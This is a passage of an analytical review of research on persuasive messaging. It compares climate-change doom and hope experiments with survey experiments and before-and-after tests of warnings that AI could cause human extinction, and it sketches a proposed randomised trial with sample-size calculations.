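The details of the experiment don't fit that account very well. Participants were offered a practical suggestion to share, rather than a catastrophic story. It said that giving up meat and dairy at two meals out of three could reduce food-related emissions by 60%, and that this was an easy way to fight climate change. People who had just read the doom message were more willing than anyone else to recommend this small personal remedy, which would be odd if they had concluded that remedies are useless.

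Three messages besides the doom message also reduced tree planting, including the letter to a child, which had raised policy support the most, and an invitation to join fellow citizens in cutting emissions. These four messages took the longest to get through. The tree task always came last, and people who had set aside fifteen minutes for a survey may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent on each message, five of the eleven appeared to increase planting, but doom was not among them, and some of the negative effects remained.

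The team raises two further possibilities. Planting a tree may seem futile to someone who has just read about climate collapse, or people who have agreed to share something may feel that they have done their part. The second seems less likely, because people who were willing to share also planted more trees, whichever message they had read. This doesn't quite rule it out, since people who care about the climate tend to do more of both.

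Another experiment, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, tested several of the same kinds of message but found some evidence that doom and gloom made people more willing to exert effort against climate change. The evidence for two other messages was more consistent. It is too early to say that doom reduces effort, but neither experiment is good evidence that it increases effort much.

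Expert intuition isn't enough to establish how these messages affect people. In a linked study, behavioural scientists and members of the public tried to predict the American results. The scientists predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group could predict the effects on tree planting.

### Messages that ask for political action

Planting a tree is a poor proxy for political action such as demanding a treaty. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, used closer measures. They randomly assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 messages or to no message, then gave everyone a chance to sign a petition, donate to a climate organisation, or write a letter to their representative, which the researchers delivered.

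The most consistently successful message gave examples of successful climate campaigning, such as the Sunrise Movement's part in the Inflation Reduction Act, and told people that taking part would make them happier. It raised an index of public advocacy, which included joining a mailing list and committing to attend a march, by 10 percentage points, and an index of political advocacy by 6 points. In exploratory analyses, most of the effect came from a stronger belief that action works, but in follow-up experiments the evidence of success and the promise of happiness worked better together than either did alone.

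A message that paired frightening forecasts with solutions and a complaint about injustice did less well. This combination follows the extended parallel process model, and AI campaigners use roughly the same approach when they propose a treaty alongside a warning. But the two messages differed in many ways besides their mood, so the comparison doesn't show that fear made the second one less effective.

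Other results from the same experiment suggest that warnings can help if they describe a threat to something people already value. The message that raised donations most described pollution as a stain on America's sacred landscapes and urged people to fight it "before it is too late". It also raised donations among Republicans. The message that produced the most letters presented climate change as a danger to the American way of life and action as patriotic. In the group that saw no message, 41% wrote a letter. The patriotic message raised the odds of writing one by 27%, which means about 47% of the people who saw it did so. It is not known how long these effects lasted, because only a quarter of the participants answered a follow-up survey two weeks later.

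Adding a few hopeful words to an alarming text seems to achieve less than building a message around success. *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis of "The 2024 State of the Climate"* describes two studies based on a real scientific report subtitled "Perilous Times on Planet Earth". The researchers found it hard to change attitudes or intentions with any version of the report. Language emphasising people's ability to act produced a modest improvement among Democrats when the text was in a journalistic format, but had little effect otherwise.

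Who is threatened may also matter. In an experiment by Spence and Pidgeon, people had more positive attitudes towards reducing climate change when asked to consider its social aspects than its personal ones. This is mildly encouraging for people who warn of a threat to all of humanity, but it fits poorly with Powell's 1965 experiment on fallout shelters, in which threats to the nation made no difference.

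### Hope, complacency and fatalism

In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) gave people either optimistic or pessimistic accounts of progress in reducing carbon emissions. The optimistic accounts made people feel less distressed, but also less motivated to do anything about climate change.

This is compatible with the success of the hopeful message in the American experiment, because the two messages gave different reasons for hope. Readers of Hornsey and Fielding's optimistic message learned that the problem was getting smaller. The Americans learned that people like them had won before and could win again, which is a reason to join in rather than relax. Similarly, an AI campaigner who reports that companies are making progress on safety might have the opposite effect from one who reports that protesters have stopped a data centre.

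Surveys support a distinction of this kind. Marlon and colleagues (2019), in *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, found that Americans who hoped people would act, or doubted that enough people would, were more likely to support climate policies and be politically active. Those who hoped God or nature would take care of the problem, or believed humans can't affect the outcome, were less likely to. Someone can therefore be pessimistic about humanity's chances and still be an activist, provided they think the outcome depends on what people do.

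*Unstoppable climate change?* (Mayer and Smith, 2019) examined fatalism in several countries and found that people who thought climate change could not be stopped were less likely to have changed their behaviour and less willing to pay to address it. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, Hickman and colleagues found that 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. Those who agreed were not necessarily fatalists, since some may have meant that humanity is doomed unless governments change course.

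Emotions show a similar pattern. *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition* found that Americans who felt hope and interest were much more likely to support climate policies. *Fear motivates and dread stalls* (Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues, 2026), a British survey of 418 people, found more support among those who felt more fear and less dread. Neither emotion predicted whether people took any action.

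We can't tell from these surveys whether fatalism leads to inaction or the reverse. Believing that nothing will help might make people give up. People who don't want to fly less or pay more tax may also adopt that belief because it gives them an excuse. Or distrust of government could produce both the fatalism and the inaction, in which case a campaign that avoided gloomy language would change neither. To find out, researchers would have to make a randomly chosen group more fatalistic and then watch what they did. The 63-country test came closest, but its result is ambiguous for the reasons given above.

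### Certainty and missed deadlines

Campaigners can make a warning more certain as well as more frightening. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, Howe and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of certainty by showing forecasts of sea-level rise to a representative sample of Americans. Each person read the most likely figure, either alone, with the worst case, or with both the best and worst cases.

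People trusted the scientists more, and accepted the message more readily, when they had read both the best and worst cases. Adding only the worst case produced no such gain. The benefit also disappeared when the scientists added that storm surges made the full damage impossible to predict. People seem more comfortable with uncertainty when it has limits than when a scientist admits it has none.

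This is a problem for every kind of AI warning. The extinction-by-default narrative is close to a single confident forecast, so it misses out on any trust that a range would earn. Someone who says there is a 10% chance of extinction has given a worst case and its probability, but usually not a best case. An honest range would run from great prosperity to the death of everyone, so wide that it may sound more like the storm surges than like a forecast with limits.

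Stronger wording from experts may not add much either. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* gave some of its 10,527 participants the standard message that scientists agree humans are causing climate change. Others read that message plus a statement that scientists agree climate change is a crisis. The standard message corrected many people's underestimates of the consensus (d = 0.47) but only slightly increased belief in climate change (d between 0.06 and 0.10) and had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding the statement about a crisis made no difference.

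A more certain warning is also easier to prove wrong, particularly if it gives a date. In 2009 Prince Charles said the world had less than 100 months to avoid catastrophic climate change. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, collected 79 predictions of climate apocalypse made since 1970 and found that the dates of 48 had already passed. They argued that failed predictions damage trust in climate science, but did not measure whether the public had noticed.

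Tornado warnings provide better evidence. About three quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false alarms, which is what one would expect if residents had stopped heeding warnings. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern states, found that the false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter. Most people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

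The public might forget AI forecasts in the same way, although a campaign's opponents have a motive to track which ones turn out wrong and remind people of them. People also know that the official service that issues tornado warnings is sometimes right, but nobody would survive to see a warning of extinction proved right.

A deadline for action can also discourage people once it passes. Prince Charles gave a date after which catastrophe would be unavoidable, not a date for the catastrophe itself. Once such a date passes, listeners who still trust the speaker should conclude that it is too late to act, and those who don't will conclude that the warning was never true. Neither group has much reason to join the campaign. Warnings that include a probability or a condition are safer. A decade in which nothing happened would not disprove Evan Hubinger's estimate of a greater than 10% chance of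 extinction within a decade, and a claim about what follows if anyone builds superintelligence has no date by which it must come true.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The climate experiments are most informative about the difference between easy responses and those that take effort. A frightening message about AI will probably also encourage sharing more than it encourages anything that takes effort, and writing one letter about a worldwide treaty can seem as futile as planting one tree. The comparison between climate and AI messages is weaker in other respects.

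Climate change has already done visible harm. In the 63-country test, the message that most increased belief reminded people of recent disasters in their own region, such as Hurricane Harvey for Americans, and asked them to write about the effects on their families. Campaigners who warn of extinction from AI have no smaller past example of it to cite. They can point to lost jobs or misbehaving chatbots, but listeners may reasonably see these as different problems.

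Climate campaigners can also say that 99% of climate scientists think humans are warming the planet. AI researchers who take extinction seriously disagree about how likely it is, with estimates ranging from a few percent to near certainty.

The politics probably favour AI campaigners more than climate campaigners, at least for now. People have had decades to learn their party's position on climate change, and the doom message lost support mainly among those already on the other side. The coalition for prohibiting superintelligence crosses party lines. Opinion on the issue is newer and fewer people have made up their minds, so a message could move them further than any climate message did, in either direction.

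The last difference is that partial remedies help with climate change. Every tonne of carbon left in the ground makes it slightly less bad, so a campaigner can truthfully tell a discouraged listener that partial success is worthwhile. The extinction-by-default narrative rules out partial remedies, so a campaigner who believes it has few small successes to offer. The best message in the American experiment consisted of small successes.

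## Randomised experiments with AI extinction messages

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on warnings about AI than on warnings about climate change. The AI experiments that mention human extinction present it as something that might happen, so they don't test the warning that AI will cause extinction unless it is stopped. They also mostly measure what people think AI might do, rather than what people want governments to do about it.

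In an early experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), some Americans read a single sentence saying that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Of these, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no such statement and 59% of those who read that AI could improve lives. The sentence made little difference to support, but it mixed extinction with milder dangers, and the experiment took place before ChatGPT existed.

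### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reported three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by ideology and gender. The experiments took place in February 2024 (3,000 Americans), May 2024 (1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons) and June 2024 (4,800 Americans).

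Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk. A second read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT was used to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing style.

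Participants then rated catastrophic outcomes, immediate harms and benefits. For "capability", they rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each one. For "likelihood", they rated how likely it was to occur within ten years, and for "impact", how significant it would be if it did. The table gives the effects of reading the catastrophe headlines. The P-values show how easily chance alone could produce an effect at least that large, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted them for testing many hypotheses at once. A value below 0.05 is conventionally considered statistically significant.

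| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
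| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. A rise of 0.28 on the five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point while the rest stay put. The June effect, measured on a ten-point scale, was about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was not statistically significant after the adjustment.

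This result also comes from the capability question, the least clear of the three. After the February experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so they added the other two. The article gives no effect size for what a campaigner would most want to know, whether the headlines made people expect a catastrophe within ten years.

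Every group, including the one that had just read about catastrophe, rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones but about equal in impact. Few people can really think that biased software would matter as much as the end of humanity, so participants were probably rating each outcome against others of its own kind, or choosing high numbers for anything that sounded bad.

The experiments provide little evidence about mobilisation. In some of them, Hoes and Gilardi also asked whether people supported a petition for responsible AI development, would sign one, or supported policies to govern AI, but the article does not report the answers. It reports nothing about a pause, and no one followed up with participants to see whether the effect lasted. The control group read nothing, so some of the difference may come from having just read about AI rather than from reading about catastrophe.

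### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test the distraction hypothesis, a common complaint about extinction warnings. It holds that talk of a speculative catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

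If the hypothesis were true of individual readers, the catastrophe headlines should have made them less concerned about present harms. In May, people who read those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But in the larger June experiment, the rating rose slightly. The June figures imply a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, so if the headlines did reduce concern, they probably reduced it by less than a fifth of a point. The estimate for the likelihood of those harms has a similar margin. This is good evidence against a large distraction effect in people who have just read a few headlines.

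*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* draws a more optimistic conclusion, treating the result as an example of one worry about AI going along with others. The February experiment supports this, since headlines about catastrophe also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm, but the effect was smaller in June and no longer statistically significant. The experiments give campaigners for present-day causes little reason to either fear or welcome extinction warnings.

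Critics who make this complaint are often thinking of institutions, though. A legislature may have time for only one AI bill in a session, and a foundation that funds research on extinction has less left for research on discrimination. This could happen even if every voter stayed as worried about both as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI as human, says that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was similarly cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

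The claim that extinction talk distracts institutions needs separate evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides one form of it into two steps, that extinction talk increases hype and investment and that these then distract from real harms. Both steps are open to doubt. For example, ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, so the two could rise together without either causing the other. The paper accepts that technology executives who lobby against regulation could distract from present harms, but questions whether they owe their prominence to talk of extinction. Researchers would need to study budgets, hearings and bills to settle this, because a survey experiment cannot show how a committee spends its time.

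### From disliking AI to wanting it restricted

An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 tested longer texts and asked more about policy. In May 2024, 3,165 Americans from a panel matched to the census took part. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words, either on how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education, or on how it would damage them. The negative article covered everyday harms rather than extinction, but its effect gives an idea of how far a warning about AI can change people's views.

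| Answer on a scale from 1 to 7 | Effect of the positive article | Effect of the negative article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a good effect on jobs, health care and other areas of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| The benefits of AI outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant effect | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No significant effect | +0.31 |

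The warning affected people more than the praise did, and it affected their opinion of AI about three times as much as their support for regulation. Perhaps most people already thought regulation was important, so their support could not rise much, or perhaps they came to dislike AI more but did not trust the government to deal with it. The last question in the table is the closest to asking about a pause, and the effect on it was also modest. Praise can affect views on regulation too. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that positive messages about AI's environmental impact made Americans less supportive of regulation.

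The negative article also made people less confident that science solves more problems than it creates. This could hurt campaigners who rely on scientists' authority to make the danger believable.

The effects may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip, so people in the two article groups were more patient on average. It is also unclear which parts of the negative article caused the effects, because everyone in that group read the whole list of harms.

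### Fear, hope and a six-month pause

A master's dissertation at the University of Oxford addressed the question more directly by measuring support for a pause. In its experiment, 1,200 Americans were randomly assigned to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles said that future AI might cause a catastrophe, either because people misused it or because it escaped control. One covered only the danger, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

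The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk more than the other articles did, even though readers found it less credible. Among its readers, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article increased it slightly more than the others, though the difference was not significant, and its readers were more likely to think that regulation would work. But the frightening article produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. People were more likely to want the pause if they felt more afraid, and less likely if they felt more hopeful.

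This fits Hornsey and Fielding's finding that good news about carbon emissions made people less motivated. Regulation may be different because it is one of the things a reader might be hopeful about.

But the dissertation is weak evidence for any firm advice. It used only one article for each mood, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Its author also warned that it tested too many things without strong hypotheses. With about 300 people in each group, it could reliably detect only shifts of around ten percentage points or more in support for a policy. None of its articles described extinction as the default outcome or called for a halt.

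An experiment on AI in education gives another reason to measure policy support separately from people's own behaviour. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* describes a test with 993 people, some of whom were told that unrestricted use of AI tools erodes children's quantitative skills. Those told this went from thinking the tools helped to thinking they did harm, and their support for collective restrictions increased, but they were willing to pay as much for the tools as before. A parent may reasonably want every child to stop using a tool while being unwilling to let their own child fall behind. AI companies say much the same about each other. Someone who keeps using a chatbot after hearing that AI may kill everyone has therefore not necessarily dismissed the warning.

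### Who gives the warning, and how close it feels

A warning may persuade people because of who gives it as well as what it says. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, set out to separate these effects. They analysed American news coverage of AI and prominent people's public statements about it, then ran a preregistered experiment within a representative survey. They randomly varied the content and source of messages about racial bias in automated decisions, job losses from automation, and the social effects of language models. They measured support for regulating AI with opinion questions and some measures closer to behaviour. Their abstract gives no results, and the experiment cannot show whose warnings about extinction people would believe, because none of the messages concerned extinction.

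The effect of an extinction warning could depend a good deal on who delivers it. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at an AI company to warn people, while Yudkowsky has been an outside critic for decades, and their audiences might judge the same sentence differently.

Concrete examples also seem to help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one story about a danger from AI, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. The story either followed one victim or gave statistics about the problem. All the stories increased concern, but those with a victim increased it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling was an invented story about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. Extinction has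 no actual victims yet, so a campaigner using this technique to warn of it would have to invent one. The experiment measured only concern, so it doesn't show whether an invented victim would also increase support for a treaty.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, suggests caution on that point. It introduced a system that helps people write a story about their own life in which some policy risk has come true. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, the story was about a 14-month wait for a medical appointment after cuts to science funding. In another, with 894, it was about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read a professionally written story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

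Writing the personal story made both risks feel closer to people's own lives by almost the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations more than reading the professional story). But the effect on policy support was 0.54 for satellites and only 0.16 for science funding. Compared with irrelevant writing, the effects were 0.67 and 0.10, and the second was not significant. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject divides people less. They also changed the policy questions between experiments, which could explain part of the gap. In the science funding experiment, people who already knew the subject well hardly changed their views on policy.

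If people respond to AI as they do to satellites, making extinction feel closer could considerably increase support for a pause. But the public has heard far more about the subject since Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments in 2024. If opinions have become harder to change, the same headlines might now have less effect.

### The missing experiment

No published randomised experiment appears to compare a warning that AI will kill everyone with a warning that it might, or to vary whether an extinction warning asks for a halt. Kestin and Soares questioned people who had heard one of the book's authors warn that AI will kill everyone, but had no comparison group. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) only ranked messages against one another.

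The probability of extinction given in a message could greatly affect how people respond. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* includes a study that asked 1,000 Americans how high the chance of extinction this century would have to be before reducing it became society's highest priority. Someone who answered 30% would have reason to put AI first if convinced that extinction was nearly certain, but not if told the risk was 10%. Someone who finds near certainty ridiculous would respond more to the 10% figure.

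A suitable trial would have five groups. Four would read versions of the same article, matched for length and type of source. Two versions would put the chance of extinction at 10% and two would call it almost certain, and one of each pair would also include a call for an international halt. The fifth group would read an unrelated article, so that everyone spent the same time reading. Some experts hold each view, so the researchers could quote them without deceiving anyone.

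The main outcome would be support for a pause, measured with a question that specified how long it would last and who would have to stop. The researchers would ask separately about a permanent ban. They would also ask how likely participants think extinction is, whether they believe a halt is achievable, whether they think anything can change the outcome, and where AI ranks among their other concerns. Participants could then write to their representative, as in the climate experiment by Goldwert and colleagues. The researchers would survey participants again some weeks later to see whether any effects had lasted.

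The required sample depends on how common support already is. Common Dreams reported a Data for Progress poll in which 68% of likely voters backed Sanders and Casar's bill. That question combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, but it gives a rough starting point. To detect a rise from 68% to 71%, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.68 × 0.32 + 0.71 × 0.29] ÷ 0.03²

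n = 7.84 × 0.4235 ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 3,690

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point change. The term in square brackets measures how much individual answers vary. Five groups of this size total about 18,500 people. If support were nearer 50%, each group would need about 4,350 people.

By the same formula, Hoes and Gilardi's June experiment, with about 1,200 people in each group, would probably have detected a shift of five points but would often have missed a shift of three. The proposed trial could detect an effect of certainty alone that was smaller than three points, because the researchers could combine the two "almost certain" groups and compare them with the two "10%" groups. It would be less able to show whether certainty has a larger effect when the message includes a demand for a halt. Detecting a three-point difference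 in that effect would take about 7,400 people in each of the four groups.

The follow-up survey would be the most expensive part. Only a quarter of the participants in the American climate experiment came back after two weeks. At that rate, about 920 people would remain in each group, enough to detect a change of roughly six points. To keep the original precision, the researchers would have to start with about 74,000 people or persuade a much larger share of participants to return.

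## Before-and-after tests of articles, videos and a public talk

Researchers have run before-and-after tests of warnings that AI will cause extinction unless it is stopped at least twice, using an article by Yudkowsky in 2023 and a talk by Soares in 2026. Both audiences moved towards the view presented, but neither test had a comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift was due to persuasion.

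### The first test of news coverage

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes Alexia Georgiadis's research for the Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that campaigns to raise awareness of threats to human survival. In December 2022 she recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people through Prolific, in ten surveys of 50, and showed each person an article or video. Most of these warned that AI could cause human extinction, including a 500-word Vox explainer and a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could end the human race.

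Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by about five points more than articles did. Support for military involvement in AI development did not rise, which slightly eases the concern that such warnings feed an arms race.

Participants also listed, before and after, the three events they thought most likely to cause extinction. Georgiadis counted a success whenever someone added AI to the list or moved it up, and 40% of people did so. This measure overstates the message's effect, because some people will change their list by chance and Georgiadis subtracted nothing for those who moved AI down. The results still suggest that many participants were indifferent. Fewer than 10% had listed AI beforehand, so roughly half must have left it off both lists, although they had just read or watched something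 about it.

A reader of the study warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. But they had signed up to take paid surveys rather than to hear about AI, so they were at least not AI enthusiasts as a group.

### A call for a shutdown and a milder article

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test with 350 Americans and seven news items, again with 50 people for each. One item was a TIME article by Yudkowsky, published on 29 March. Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone builds superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments, and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

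Another item, *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever*, appeared in the same magazine a month earlier. Barten and Yampolskiy (2023) cited a survey in which nearly half of 731 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. They asked for more safety researchers and for work on how to regulate AI, but not for a halt to AI development.

| Item | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (points) | Rise in concern (0 to 10) | Rise in likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause (0 to 10) |
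|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's article, TIME | 11 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Gary Marcus on a six-month pause, CNBC | 9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments, CNN | 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "How to stop AI going rogue", The Economist | 8 | 1.5 | No figure |
| White House response to AI fears, Fox News video | 8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| AI "godfather" on AI wiping out humanity, Fox News article | 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
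| Barten and Yampolskiy's article, TIME | 4 | 1.3 | No figure |

Yudkowsky's TIME article raised readers' estimates of the chance of extinction most, and the milder TIME article tied for last. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two kinds of message, and it suggests that ordinary readers do not dismiss a warning because it is nearly certain of extinction, at least on average and at first. Yudkowsky's readers also became more willing to vote, which suggests that the article did not leave them hopeless. But the two articles raised concern about extinction by the same amount.

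The Observatory thought that trust in the outlet explained much of the variation, since more than 80% of participants had some trust in CNN, CNBC, The Economist and TIME, against about 58% for Fox News. Trust in the magazine can't explain the gap between two articles in TIME, but other differences could. Yudkowsky's article is considerably longer, and the Observatory found that longer articles tended to have larger effects. His article also includes an email from his partner about a little girl losing a tooth, and his fear that she will not grow up. The length or these personal details could have moved readers more than the article's certainty did.

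The Fox video may also have contained the narrative. It has the same title as a Fox News report, *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, about a briefing where a journalist read out Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone would die. The press secretary laughed and thanked the journalist "for the drama". If that was the clip, viewers saw the claim treated as a joke and still raised their estimate by about eight points. Their concern rose less than any other group's.

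### How much a seven-point gap can tell us

Fifty readers per article is very few. The uncertainty depends on how much individual changes varied, for which the Observatory's posts give no figure. Suppose that the standard deviation of those changes was 20 percentage points, which is plausible when answers can run from 0 to 100. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 50 is then

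20 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 4 points

and the 95% margin of error around the gap of seven points is

7 ± 1.96 × 4, or from −0.8 to 14.8.

On that assumption, the data are compatible with the stronger article having anywhere from no advantage to twice the observed advantage. If the standard deviation were 15, the range would be 1.1 to 12.9, which just excludes zero.

Even that overstates the evidence for a difference, because these were the highest and lowest of seven results. If all seven items had worked equally well, with a standard deviation of 20, the expected gap between the highest and lowest would be about 7.6 points from chance alone, slightly more than the Observatory found. The Observatory also ran a separate survey for each item and does not describe assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. A trial would need about 130 readers of each article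 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of seven points.

The average rise across all seven items is much more reliable. It was about 7.6 points, with a margin of error of roughly two points on the same assumption, and is close to the 6.8 points in the first study. Chance does not explain the rise, but other explanations remain possible because there was no comparison group.

The Observatory is a campaign group, but to its credit it published a poor result for the milder article, which its own director, Otto Barten, co-wrote.

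### Support for a six-month pause

The Existential Risk Observatory also asked the April participants about policy and reported their answers in a companion post. A few weeks earlier, an open letter had called for AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Observatory asked whether companies should do this, and whether the US government should enforce a ban on such training if they did not stop quickly.

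| Question | "Yes" before | "Yes" after | "Yes" or "Maybe" before | "Yes" or "Maybe" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should AI labs pause for at least six months? | 24% | 39% | 61% | 73% |
| Should the government enforce it if they don't? | 22% | 35% | 56% | 69% |

These are large changes for a single article or video, and they are further up the ladder than a rise in estimated risk. They are in the same direction as the result of the randomised experiment in the Oxford dissertation. Most people still did not say yes after seeing the item. The number who said yes rose for every item except the one from Fox News, where it fell.

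Support for a pause was clearest after the CNN and CNBC items, in which a professor asked for one. In both groups, 54% ended up wanting the labs to stop, a larger share than among Yudkowsky's readers, even though his readers' estimate of the danger had risen further. One reason may be that the question matched what the professors had asked for, whereas Yudkowsky had told his readers that a six-month moratorium would be better than nothing but asked for far too little. The Observatory did not ask about an indefinite worldwide halt or airstrikes, so its results don't show whether his article persuaded people to support his own remedy.

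The voting question asked how likely people were to vote in a referendum on a temporary halt, not which way they would vote. Someone who found the article absurd might have become more likely to vote against a halt. Since support rose at the same time, most of the increase in likelihood of voting probably came from supporters, but the average can't show that.

### Soares at Harvard

The March 2026 event at Harvard tested the narrative at greater length. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that systems trained on human writing may be better able to understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

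Kestin and Soares asked attendees for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. This condition fits the book's claim well, but it makes the answers hard to compare with those from surveys without it. Among the 89 people whose before-and-after answers they could match, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

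The paper's summary instead gives the rise in the median, from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look three times as large. Attendees chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median answer moved up by one range. The mean is the better guide because 61% of attendees did not change their answer. The average attendee left thinking that disaster was slightly more likely than not, which is far from the near certainty of the book's title.

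| Familiarity with the argument beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' views shifted most, and they became much more confident in their answers, as one would expect if they were learning something. This is encouraging for campaigners because most of the public are newcomers. The fall among the ten experts comes from two people. It is slightly more informative that none of the ten moved up, but people who know an argument well have usually made up their minds about it.

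Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Hearing many striking new arguments might have led some attendees to underrate how much they had known before, which would produce some of the same pattern. The newcomers had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93% of the matched attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Agreement had little room to rise and was 96% afterwards, though the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

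Dropout is unlikely to account for the whole rise. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 have no matching second answer, and some may have left because they were unimpressed. If none of the 40 had changed their minds, the average rise would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4. For there to have been no average rise, the estimates of those 40 people would have had to fall by 14 points on average.

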